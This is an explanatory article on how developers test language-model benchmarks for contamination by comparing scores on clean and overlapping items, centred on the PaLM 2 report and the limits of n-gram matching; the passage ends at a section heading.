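# The PaLM 2 report's test for benchmark contamination, and how far such tests can be trusted

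## How comparing clean and overlapping test items is meant to reveal contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, used to measure a language model's ability, such as reading comprehension or arithmetic, on material that is new to the model. Benchmark contamination is the presence of these test items, or close versions of them, in the model's training data. A model trained on those items may reproduce memorized answers, and its score then overstates its ability.

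Since 2020, several developers have checked for contamination by setting aside the benchmark items whose text overlaps the training data, scoring the model on the rest, and seeing whether the score falls. Google used a version of this test in its 2023 technical report on the language model PaLM 2 and found small or inconsistent differences. The design comes from the reports on two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Google's PaLM (2022).

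### How test items get into training data

Language models learn mostly from text crawled from the web, more than anyone could read. Benchmarks are on the web too, so their items can end up in the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, says they get in through web pages that quote them, synthetic training data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include their own evaluation portion. Overlap can also arise because many benchmark builders take passages from Wikipedia or other sites, which were online before the benchmark existed.

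In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched three large bodies of web text for items from 24 widely used benchmarks and found non-trivial overlap for 12 of them. The highest rate was 40%, for the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, though for reading tasks they searched for the passages, not the questions. When they did search for questions, most of the ones they found appeared next to the correct answer.

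Sometimes the overlap comes from a mistake in assembling the data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic problems (38.9%) shared a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens with the training data, because the test and the training set came from the same pool of problems. Removing those items changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points.

A model that scores 80% on a contaminated test may have worked out all its correct answers or remembered some of them from training, and the score would be the same either way. Two models trained on different data may also have seen different parts of the test, which makes their ranking unreliable. The direct remedy is to retrain the model without the test items and compare scores, but this is too expensive for a large model. Developers therefore rely on post-hoc analysis, which compares the finished model's results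 on different groups of items.

### The steps of the test

The first step is to normalise the text. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) converted everything to lower case and ignored punctuation and spacing, so that a stray comma or capital letter would not hide a match.

A program next searches the training data for each n-gram in the test item. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, which are the word fragments that a language model reads. An item of L words contains L − n + 1 overlapping n-grams, so a 27-word question has twenty 8-grams, the first running from word 1 to word 8 and the last from word 20 to word 27. The choice of n is a compromise, since short runs match stock phrases by accident and long runs miss a copy in which somebody changed a word.

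A threshold then sets the share of an item that must match the training data before the item is flagged. At a threshold of zero, any match is enough. Suppose a web page contains 13 consecutive words of the 27-word question and nothing else from it. Those 13 words contain six 8-grams, so 30% of the question's 8-grams match. The question would be flagged at a threshold of zero but not at 70%. To reach 70%, a single copied stretch would have to be 21 words long.

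Removing the flagged items leaves the clean subset. The last step is to compare the model's score on the clean subset with its score on the full benchmark. This requires no further training, only sorting the model's answers by whether the item was flagged.

As Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, developers infer that contamination has not affected a model's results if the model does about equally well on the clean and overlapping items. That inference depends on the matching rule sorting the items correctly and on the two groups being equally hard.

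### The estimated performance gain

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, named the comparison the estimated performance gain (EPG). The EPG is the score on the full benchmark minus the score on the clean subset, so a positive EPG means that the score falls when the flagged items are removed.

Where the score is an average over items, the EPG has a simple structure. Let p be the flagged share of the benchmark. The full score is then a weighted average of the two groups:

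full score = p × flagged score + (1 − p) × clean score

Subtracting the clean score from both sides gives

EPG = p × (flagged score − clean score)

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, the matching rule flags 200. The model answers 160 of the flagged questions correctly (80%) and 560 of the other 800 (70%), so its full score is 720 out of 1,000, or 72%. The EPG is 72 − 70 = 2 points, which equals the flagged share of the benchmark (0.2) times the 10-point gap between flagged and unflagged questions.

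So the EPG can be small even when the gap between flagged and clean questions is large. In the example, the model does 10 points better on the flagged questions, but this raises the benchmark score by only 2 points because four fifths of the benchmark is clean. Singh and colleagues consider this an advantage of the measure, since even a huge gap hardly changes the reported score if only two items are flagged. But the EPG does not directly measure how much exposure helps on an item the model has seen. The gap between the groups is a closer measure of that.

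The identity fails for metrics that do not average over items. BLEU, a measure of translation quality, for example, pools word matches over the whole test set. For GPT-3's German-to-English test, the formula gives 1.6 points, while subtracting the published scores gives 2.2.

### GPT-3 and the reading rule

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove benchmark text from GPT-3's training data before training, but a bug left some of it in. Retraining the 175-billion-parameter model was too expensive, so they used this test to measure the effects of the remaining text.

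They made their rule broad so that they could trust the clean subset, even though this meant flagging many harmless items. For each benchmark they set n near the length of its shortest items, with a minimum of 8 words and a maximum of 13, except for puzzles made of single words, where they used 2. A single n-word match anywhere in the training data flagged an item.

Brown and colleagues took similar clean and full scores to mean that contamination, even if present, had no significant effect on the reported result. If the clean score was lower by more than 1% or 2%, they thought the model may have overfitted to items it had seen. The two scores barely differed on most benchmarks, although the rule flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks. They concluded that either their method had overstated the contamination or contamination had little effect, but they could not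 determine which from the test.

The published counts show how much the results of the same procedure vary from one benchmark to the next. The EPG column below is the difference between the full and clean scores.

| Benchmark | Items | Flagged | Score, flagged | Score, clean | Score, full | EPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1,838 | 29% | 89.9 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 3.0 |
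| Winograd (pronoun puzzles) | 273 | 60% | 90.2 | 86.2 | 88.6 | 2.4 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 5,153 | 43% | 86.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 0.4 |
| SAT Analogies | 374 | 0.5% | 100.0 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 0.2 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,536 | 93% | 37.0 | 29.5 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 11,873 | 94% | 69.9 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 1.4 |
| QuAC (reading comprehension) | 7,353 | 99% | 44.3 | 54.1 | 44.3 | −9.8 |

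PIQA gave the clearest warning of possible contamination. The rule flagged 29% of its items, and the score dropped by 3 points when they were removed. The formula gives the same drop, since the flagged share (526 of 1,838 items) times the 10.6-point gap between flagged and clean items is 3.0 points. GPT-3's training data included some of the web pages that the benchmark's writers had used. Brown and colleagues suspected that the copied items were simply easier but could not prove it, and they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

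Winograd also got an asterisk. The paper's text gives 45% flagged and a fall of 2.6% on the clean subset, but the appendix counts 164 flagged items out of 273, which is 60%. More importantly, manual inspection found 132 of the puzzles in the training data, in a different format from the one in the test. The score difference alone would have been poor evidence of this contamination. Singh and colleagues divide the EPG by the standard error of a score on a subset the size of the clean one. By that measure, PIQA's 3.0 points come to about 2.8 standard errors. Because only 109 clean Winograd puzzles remained, Winograd's 2.4 points come to just 0.8 standard errors, a difference that chance could easily have produced.

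LAMBADA is a similar case. Brown and colleagues judged that much of its overlap was genuine, yet the score on its clean items was within half a point of the score on the full set.

The method failed on the three reading-comprehension sets because it flagged more than 90% of the items. For QuAC, the clean subset had only 38 of the 7,353 questions. A score on so few questions is a weak basis for comparison, as the EPG of almost minus 10 points illustrates. In every overlap that the researchers inspected, the training data contained the source passage but not the questions and answers, so the model had gained background knowledge but no answers it could recite. Five other benchmarks, four built from Wikipedia and one from children's books, were almost entirely in the training data, and OpenAI left their results out of the paper.

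The shortage of clean items recurred after GPT-3. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adopted the EPG with 8-grams but could not obtain a good estimate for MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, because too much of it matched even at higher thresholds. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) followed GPT-3's 13-gram matching protocol and re-scored its models without the flagged items.

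### PaLM

Google's researchers first adopted OpenAI's procedure with few changes. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) repeated the overlap analysis for a model called FLAN, along with its caveats, including that broad matching probably flags harmless items. It also warned that a larger training set may cause more harmless items to be flagged, and FLAN's was almost five times the size of GPT-3's.

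The PaLM report of 2022 changed the rule, which had relied on a single 13-gram match. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) explains that such a match does not show how much of an item appears in the training data, and that the earlier rule ignores how the benchmark was built. The yes-or-no reading test BoolQ, for instance, takes its passages word for word from the web, but not its questions and answers. Its items can therefore overlap heavily with the training data without giving the model an unfair advantage.

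Later papers disagree on PaLM's exact rule. *Llama 2*, Jiang and colleagues, and Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, all say the rule flags an item if at least 70% of its 8-grams occur in the training data. Singh and colleagues give the same numbers in their text, but their summary table lists 13 tokens with a threshold of 0.7. All of these accounts are second-hand, but the 8-gram version has better support because four descriptions agree on it and only one table differs. The 15-token rule in that table is PaLM 2's.

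PaLM's rule uses a smaller n and a higher threshold than GPT-3's. Shorter runs are easier to match, but an item needs many matches to be flagged, so on balance the rule is much stricter. Jiang and colleagues left it out of an experiment in filtering training data because it would have removed very few documents.

According to Ravaut and colleagues, PaLM's researchers also limited the test to ten benchmarks whose construction put them at risk, and split each into a clean and a flagged part. Even the stricter rule flagged a large share of these benchmarks, between 20% and 85% according to Singh and colleagues.

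The PaLM report concluded that the gaps between the two parts were mostly small. The EPGs that Singh and colleagues tabulate run from −0.6 to 4.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM and from −5.8 to 3.5 for the largest version. The gap between flagged and clean items that an EPG implies depends on p, the share of items flagged. An EPG of 3.5 points means a gap of 17.5 points if a fifth of the benchmark is flagged, but only about 4 points if 85% is. A negative EPG means that the model did better on the clean items, and having seen the flagged ones in training does not readily explain that.

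## What the PaLM 2 report tested and found

In its 2023 report on PaLM 2, PaLM's successor, Google again compared flagged and clean items, but used different benchmarks and a different matching rule. This account relies on two later compilations of developers' contamination checks rather than on Google's own text. The fuller one is a table by Singh and colleagues, who call its results approximate and computed EPGs from developers' published figures where they could. They list two checks for PaLM 2.

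| Benchmarks | Length of a match | Items flagged | EPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, XL-Sum and WikiLingua (summarisation) | 15 tokens, threshold zero | 9–47% | 0.3–0.6 |
| Language proficiency exams | 25 tokens | not available | not available |

All the usable figures therefore come from summarisation, in which a model reads a text and writes a short version of it.

The other compilation is a public database that CONDA, a workshop on data contamination, built from volunteers' submissions. Ameya Prabhu's entry, *Added Contamination Info on Old Models*, covers PaLM 2 and four earlier models. It includes the same three summarisation datasets and gives 15-grams as the match length for PaLM 2. Prabhu pools the datasets of all five models, but Singh and colleagues list no summarisation datasets for the other four, so these three almost certainly belong to PaLM 2. The entry is weaker evidence for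 the match length, because it also gives 15-grams for the original PaLM, where most accounts give 8-grams.

### One match in a long article

For PaLM 2's summarisation sets, Google dropped the 70% threshold it had used for PaLM. It flagged an item on a single match, as OpenAI had for GPT-3, but required the matching text to be slightly longer.

The effect of that change depends on the length of the text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that XSum articles average 567 tokens and their summaries 25, using GPT-2's tokenizer. An article of that length contains 553 overlapping 15-token runs, and a match on any one of them would flag it. PaLM's rule required 70% of the article's 8-grams to match, so a single copied stretch would have to be at least 399 tokens long to flag it.

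Neither Singh and colleagues nor Prabhu specifies whether Google searched for the article, the summary or both, which makes a flag hard to interpret. News articles quote speeches and statements that other outlets also print, so 15 matching tokens in an article may show only that the same quotation appeared elsewhere in the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, searched a public training dataset for benchmark text, and their example of an overlap with summarisation tests was a line of quoted speech from the news. A match in the summary is more serious, because the summary is the answer the model has to produce, and 15 tokens are 60% of an average XSum summary.

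### The three datasets and their scoring

In XSum, a model has to summarize a BBC news article in one sentence. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, collected 226,711 articles from 2010 to 2017 and set aside 11,334 for testing. BBC articles often open with a sentence that sums up the story. The researchers removed that sentence and used it as the reference summary, the human-written text they compared a model's output with.

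*XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021) extends the task to 44 languages. It uses about a million BBC articles and takes the bold paragraph of one or two sentences near the top of each as the summary. The number of articles per language ranges from 301,444 in English to 1,101 in Scottish Gaelic.

WikiLingua uses how-to guides from the website WikiHow, with summaries in 18 languages. *WikiLingua* (2020) presents it as a test of cross-lingual summarisation, where the guide is in one language and the summary in another.

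Two of the three datasets come from the same news site, and a crawl of that site would collect each article together with its reference summary. But the summary comes before the article on the web page, while in the test the model sees the article and has to produce the summary.

Researchers commonly score summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a model's summary shares with a reference summary. A common variant, ROUGE-2, counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. If the reference is "a small plane landed on a beach in Portugal" and the model writes "a light plane landed on a beach", they share four word pairs. That is 50% of the eight pairs in the reference and 67% of the six in the model's version. The harmonic mean of these two percentages gives a score of about 57 out of 100.

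Real scores are much lower, because a good summary can use different words. On XSum, Narayan and colleagues found that copying the article's first remaining sentence scored 1.6 on ROUGE-2, and copying the best-matching sentence scored 8.8. A model that Hasan and colleagues trained on XL-Sum scored above 11 in all ten languages they benchmarked, and above 15 in some. Singh and colleagues do not name the metric behind PaLM 2's EPGs, but it is probably ROUGE.

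Exposure could help a model on these tests by letting it reproduce the reference summary or add facts that the article leaves out. Hasan and colleagues asked annotators to check about 250 article–summary pairs in each of ten languages. They found information that a reader could not infer from the article in 37% of the English XL-Sum summaries, and in 72% of the XSum summaries they checked for comparison. In XL-Sum, more than three quarters of these cases involved details such as a first name, a job title or the full form of an acronym. A model could also have learned such details from other text, so including one in a summary does not prove that the model has seen the test item.

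### What the figures allow

An EPG of 0.3 to 0.6 points is small, but the gap between flagged and clean scores is larger, because it equals the EPG divided by the flagged share. Singh and colleagues give only the ranges of the EPG and the flagged share, not the pair of values for each dataset, so the four combinations of the ranges' endpoints set the limits on the gap.

| EPG | Gap if 9% of items are flagged | Gap if 47% of items are flagged |
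|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.6 | 6.7 points | 1.3 points |

The gap on any one dataset could therefore be anywhere from about 0.6 to 6.7 points. If both ranges cover all three datasets, the dataset with 9% of its items flagged must have an EPG of at least 0.3, and hence a gap of at least 3.3 points. Its small EPG would then be due more to the low share of flagged items than to similar scores on the two groups.

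A gap of several points is large on this scale. If a hypothetical model scored 15 on a whole dataset, with 47% of the items flagged and an EPG of 0.3, it would score 14.7 on the clean items and 15.3 on the flagged ones, a small difference. With 9% flagged and an EPG of 0.6, it would score 14.4 on the clean items and 21.1 on the flagged ones, almost 50% higher. The model could reach 21.1 by reproducing about one in thirteen of the flagged summaries word for word and averaging 14.4 on the rest.

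These calculations assume that the benchmark score is an average over items, as ROUGE scores usually are. For a multilingual dataset, a developer may instead compute a score for each language and average those, so that Scottish Gaelic counts as much as English. The formula then holds within each language, but not for the dataset as a whole.

Even an exact gap would not measure how much exposure helped, because flagged and clean items may differ in difficulty. *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (2022) reports that the original PaLM scored 2.6 BLEU points lower on the clean subset of a German-to-English test than on the full set. The researchers then scored Google Translate on the same sentences, as a system without the overlap, and its score fell by 2.1 points. Most of PaLM's drop therefore probably came from harder sentences in the clean subset, leaving only 0.5 points as a benefit from overlap.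 BLEU and ROUGE are different scales, but a much smaller difference in difficulty could explain an entire EPG of 0.3 to 0.6. A difference in the other direction could hide a larger benefit from exposure.

### How far the result reaches

Removing the flagged items changed PaLM 2's scores on three summarisation datasets by less than a point. This result is too narrow to show that contamination had little effect on most of the model's scores. That conclusion would require similar figures for reasoning, coding and question answering, and the table has none for PaLM 2. For the proficiency exams, which are closer to question answering, the table includes neither the share of items flagged nor an EPG.

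The earlier PaLM analysis cannot fill the gap either. Its ten benchmarks mainly tested question answering, reading comprehension and common sense, and none was a summarisation set, so the two checks share no dataset on which the models could be compared. The checks also used different matching rules, and PaLM 2 was a new model with its own training data.

Memorisation probably also helps less in summarisation than in tasks with short answers. The article is already in the prompt, so having seen it in training adds little information. A model that partly remembers the reference summary may match a few more of its word pairs. On a question with one short answer, remembering that answer raises the score from zero to full marks. A small effect on summaries is therefore weak evidence of a small effect on exam questions or programming problems. When Google later trained Gemini models on benchmark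 material deliberately, the gains on a commonsense test and a coding test were much larger.

The result may not hold for every version of PaLM 2. Singh and colleagues give a single row for the model without stating its size, and PaLM's EPGs differed between its smallest and largest versions.

### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers cannot repeat the PaLM 2 comparison because Google keeps the training data private. The main evidence is therefore what developers disclose, and they often give little detail. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the flagship models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. A developer passed if it had made its training data public, or had published overlap figures for the benchmarks it reported and described its method clearly. Nine passed, four through open data and five through published analyses or filtering of the training data.

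In their review, Zhang and colleagues assessed Google on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a later model than PaLM 2, and failed it for giving too little detail about its method. The other 20 developers that failed had published no analysis. The standard was modest, since the reviewers did not judge the quality of the methods.

Outsiders can also look for signs of memorization in the model's behaviour. They can test whether it completes a test item when given the start, whether it assigns high probability to even the unusual words in an item, or whether it assigns higher probability to the benchmark in its original order than in a shuffled one. Zhang and colleagues consider these methods useful as a check on developers' figures but no substitute for them. Some of the methods work only if the item appeared often enough in training, and a developer could train a model not to reveal its training data.

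Another option is to search public web data for the benchmark, which anyone can request through Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. A match shows that the text was available online to developers, but not that a particular model trained on it.

Zhang and colleagues also designed a procedure that keeps the training data private. The developer runs a public script on its own data and gives an outside group an overlap score for each test item. The group then combines the scores and publishes the totals. The script measures overlap with the input and with the reference answer separately, a distinction missing from the accounts of PaLM 2. The company Writer ran it for its model Palmyra X and found some overlap on 13 of 27 test sets, including XSum. Few other developers showed interest, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to a lack of incentives.

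A more recent audit suggests that disclosure is still rare. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) examined 38 documents: 12 system cards, which developers publish alongside their models, 19 benchmark papers and seven reports by outside evaluators. Eight documents (21%) mentioned a control against test items in the training data, and only two (5%) fully reported one. None of the system cards mentioned one.

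These rates probably understate how often developers disclose controls somewhere in their documents, because the two coders counted only controls that applied to the first capability score in each document. For example, an overlap analysis of three summarisation datasets would count only if that first score came from one of those datasets.

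## Whether text matching finds the test items a model has seen

A comparison of flagged and clean items is only as reliable as the matching rule that sorts them. The rule can leave an item that the model saw in training in the clean subset (a false negative), or flag an item whose overlap gives the model no help (a false positive).

### How sorting errors change the estimate

Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally hard items and the model saw 40 of them in training. It has a 50% chance of answering an unseen item correctly and a 60% chance for a seen one. Its expected score on the full benchmark is 54, so exposure has inflated the score by 4 points. Suppose the rule flags only 10 of the 40 seen items. The other 30 stay in the clean subset and raise its expected score to 53.3, so the EPG is only 0.7 points.

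The general relation, for equally hard items, is

EPG = gain per seen item × (seen share of the full benchmark − seen share of the clean subset)

Here that is 10 × (0.40 − 0.33), or about 0.7. The same model and benchmark give very different results under other rules:

| Items the rule flags | Flagged score | Clean score | EPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 seen | 60 | 50 | 4 |
| 10 seen | 60 | 53.3 | 0.7 |
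| 40 seen, 40 unseen | 55 | 50 | 4 |
| 10 seen, 30 unseen | 52.5 | 55 | −1 |

In the third row, false positives add unseen items to the flagged group, which halves the gap between the groups from 10 points to 5. The EPG is still correct on average, but only 20 clean items remain. The standard error of a score on 20 items is about 11 points, which is too large to detect an effect of 4 points. In the fourth row, the rule makes both errors. The EPG is negative even though exposure raised the score, because half of the clean subset consists of seen items, a larger share than in the benchmark as a whole.

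Both errors occur in practice. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, warns that Quranic verses, hadith and stock instructions appear both in benchmarks and in thousands of ordinary documents. One such passage matched 11,485 documents. In GPT-3's symbol-insertion task, the model had to remove stray punctuation from a word. Brown and colleagues found high overlap but no effect on performance. Their matching program ignored punctuation, so it matched the plain word wherever it occurred.

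Shortcuts in the search can cause false negatives. The program used for *Jais 3* checks the training text at intervals. At the default of 10 tokens, it could have missed 7.61% of the benchmark entries. The developers shortened the interval to 3 tokens, which removed that risk.

### Four matching rules compared

Singh and colleagues tested how much the choice of rule matters. They compared three rules based on earlier model reports with a new one, longest match, which counts only the longest stretch of overlap. Each rule gives an item a score between 0 and 1, which is then compared with the threshold.

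The table applies the rules to a 27-token question with n set to 8. In one case a web page contains a run of 16 tokens from the question. In the other, two unrelated pages each contain a different run of 8.

| Rule | Based on | What it measures | One run of 16 | Two runs of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token match | GPT-3 | Share of tokens inside any matching n-gram | 59% | 59% |
| N-gram match | PaLM | Share of n-grams that match | 45% | 10% |
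| Token extend | Llama 2 | As token match, but a run may continue past a few differing tokens | 59% | 59% |
| Longest match | New | Share of tokens in the longest run | 59% | 30% |

Longest match gives less weight to an item whose overlap consists of short fragments from different places. Maths word problems often contain such fragments, for example "a mosaic with chips of".

The researchers applied the rules to 13 benchmarks and seven models whose training data they could search: four Llama 1 models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion. Because they had no list of the items that had helped each model, they assumed that a good rule flags items on which the model does better. For each model and benchmark, they chose the threshold that gave the largest EPG relative to its standard error.

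Longest match found a significant gain in 54 of the 91 model–benchmark pairs, compared with 37 for n-gram match, 36 for token match and 33 for token extend. It was also the only rule to find a significant gain on the maths tests GSM8K and MATH and the programming test MBPP. But the other rules usually did better on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending for a passage.

The length of a match mattered on almost every benchmark. When n was above 8, the clean subset still contained items on which the models did better. For Llama 65B on PIQA, n-gram match found overlap in 67.9% of items at n = 8 but in 33.8% at n = 10. The EPG never rose much above 4 points with n at 10 or more, but it was at least 10 points with n at 8 and the best rule for that benchmark. Requiring a run to occur more than once in the training data also produced false negatives. Allowing a few mismatched tokens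 made little difference because it barely changed how the rule ranked the items.

With the best rule for each benchmark, the estimated gain from contamination for Llama 65B was 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The larger Pythia models gained roughly 2 to 8 points on benchmarks where the effect was significant. They showed no significant effect on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, although lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of the items. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers have underestimated the effect of contamination, probably because their rules missed contaminated items.

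The largest figures call for caution because choosing a rule by the gain it finds can favour one that merely flags easy items. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend the method only for rules that are already likely to capture contamination. Choosing the best of many thresholds also tends to push an estimate upwards, because some thresholds show large gains by chance. The method cannot establish a zero effect either. If flagged items bring no gain, it treats them as false positives, although the model may have seen them and failed to benefit. It also gives no usable answer when a rule flags almost all of a benchmark, as with GPT-3's reading-comprehension tests, or almost none of it.

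### What this suggests about PaLM 2

PaLM 2's summarisation check used 15-token matches. Singh and colleagues tested lengths on either side of this, 13 and 20 tokens, and on most benchmarks both missed items that mattered. Google's rule probably missed some too, but this is an inference, since the study included neither PaLM 2 nor any summarisation test.

The risk of missing a copy differs between the two parts of a summarisation item. A 15-token rule would rarely miss a near-copy of a whole news article, because one match anywhere in it is enough. A 25-token reference summary contains only 11 runs of 15 tokens that could match. If a copy of the summary differs only in the 13th token, the two matching runs are each 12 tokens long, so a 15-token rule misses the copy, while an 8-token rule finds it. Shared quotations can also cause false positives in the articles, so Google's rule may have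 produced both kinds of error, which together can hide a real effect.

### Llama 3

Meta followed Singh and colleagues' approach in its analysis of Llama 3, with one important difference. It flagged an item when a large enough share of its tokens lay inside matching 8-grams, which is token match rather than the recommended longest match. For each benchmark, it chose the threshold that gave the largest significant EPG across three model sizes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives these results, among others:

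| Benchmark | Flagged | EPG, 8B | EPG, 70B | EPG, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

PIQA has almost the same share of flagged items as Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Yet for the largest model, the implied score gap between flagged and clean items is about 15 points on PIQA and 1.5 on Natural Questions. So the share of flagged items is a poor guide to the effect on the score. Meta concluded that contamination had virtually no effect on Natural Questions. The flagged overlaps may have contained nothing useful, or the model may have learned the answers from other text.

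The BIG-Bench Hard estimate is less reliable than its size suggests, because it is based on the 5% of items that remained clean, and these may come from harder tasks than the rest.

Meta found too many matches to produce a usable estimate for MMLU-Pro, and it had the same problem with HumanEval, MBPP and MMLU, the test that MMLU-Pro extends. Singh and colleagues had found that longest match outperformed the other rules on those last three, so a different rule from Meta's might have produced a usable estimate.

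### Semantic duplicates

All of these rules look for shared wording, so they can all miss a semantic duplicate, which has the same content as a test item in different words. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a training corpus translated into 36 languages, warns that translated test items can also evade text matching and still inflate scores. Its developers therefore filtered the English originals before translating them for a training experiment.

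In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common semantic duplicates are in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They counted a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this with different code and variable names.

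The researchers searched a 1% sample of the pre-training data and all of the later training data. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and then used a language model to classify whether the closest matches were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for all of the MBPP problems. When checked against 190 pairs labelled by hand, the model mislabelled at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates and missed many real duplicates, so the true rates are probably higher.

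Text matching found few of these duplicates. GPT-3's 13-gram rule would have removed 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates. Seven filters combined would have removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the training data, despite the developers' filtering. The developers have since corrected this.

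People may disagree about whether all of these duplicates count as contamination. MBPP consists of basic programming exercises, and a model that learns to flatten lists from ordinary code has arguably learned the skill the test is meant to measure. Singh and colleagues raise a similar problem for factual questions, since a model has to learn the facts from some text.

To see whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on copies or rewritten versions of half of a benchmark, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The largest effect was on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that require several steps of reasoning. With either exact copies or rewritten versions, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, which is the gain of up to 22 points that the paper highlights. Training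 on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates barely changed the score, so similarity of topic does not explain the gain.

Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Training on rewritten problems from half of MBPP raised accuracy by 9 points on that half and 7 on the other. It also raised the score on HumanEval, the related benchmark, by 12 points, which suggests that the model had learned something more general. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version of them lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. After training on rewritten MuSR problems, Olmo 3 did no better on the related benchmark, but this is weak evidence because its score there was close to chance throughout.

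A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. The researchers estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They applied that rate to half of MuSR, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten puzzles. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the benchmark than models trained only on the ordinary examples. Part of Olmo 3's advantage came from the comparison model getting worse during training. The search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows that duplicates can raise scores but does not measure inflation in Olmo 3's published scores.

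On MuSR, even a perfect matching rule would greatly underestimate the gain from contamination. After training on exact copies of half the puzzles, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the other. A perfect rule would flag the first half and give an EPG of 0.3 points, although the training had raised the full score by more than 21 points. When training on some items also improves answers to the rest, the score on the clean subset no longer shows how the model would have scored without that training.

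### Matching in late 2026

Developers still rely on text matching, though some now add other methods. In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (September 2026) used 5-grams to compare benchmarks with the pre-training data of a small model from the carmaker Xpeng. Their rule gives rare phrases more weight and scores the overlap with questions and answers separately. They also searched for semantic duplicates, but only in the much smaller dataset used for later instruction training.

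Yang and colleagues report EPGs for eight benchmarks, ranging from −2.3 points on MBPP to 1.7 on GSM8K, and conclude that contamination had limited impact. They do not give the share of items flagged, so readers cannot work out the gap between flagged and clean items. Test items that appeared in the pre-training data only as paraphrases would also have stayed in the clean subset.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes filtering later training data with a similar combination of 8- and 13-grams, embeddings and a language model that judges the closest matches.

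*K2-Horizon* used text matching to remove benchmark text from the training data. A program looked for a shared run of 8 tokens, extended the match and scored the result, and every document that scored 0.85 or higher was deleted. This had removed 88,625 documents when the report's figures were compiled, mostly for near-exact copies of test items. The report acknowledges that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated items. This limit matters because about 10 trillion tokens of the models' pre-training data are synthetic, including reworded existing material.

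## Whether the score difference measures the effect of exposure

Even if a matching rule finds exactly the items that were in a model's training data, the score difference can misstate the effect of exposure, because those items may be harder or easier than the rest. Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 100 items were in the training data. Without that exposure, the model would have scored 40% on them, and it scores 50% on the other 60. If exposure raises its score on the 40 items by 10 points, it scores 50% on both groups and the EPG is zero. But its full score would have been 46% without exposure, so exposure inflated it by 4 points.

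With p as the share of items seen, the EPG is the sum of two terms:

EPG = p × gain from exposure + p × (score on seen items without exposure − clean score)

The first term is the true inflation. The second is selection bias, which arises because the groups differ in difficulty. In the example, the terms are 4 and −4. The table varies the example but keeps 40 seen items and a clean score of 50.

| Seen items, without exposure | Gain from exposure | Seen items, actual score | True inflation | EPG |
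|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 40 | 4 | −4 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 4 |

In the last row, the bias is in the opposite direction. The seen items are easier, so the EPG shows a gain that does not exist. The scores in the first row match those in the last row for both groups, so one model's scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Why seen items differ from the rest

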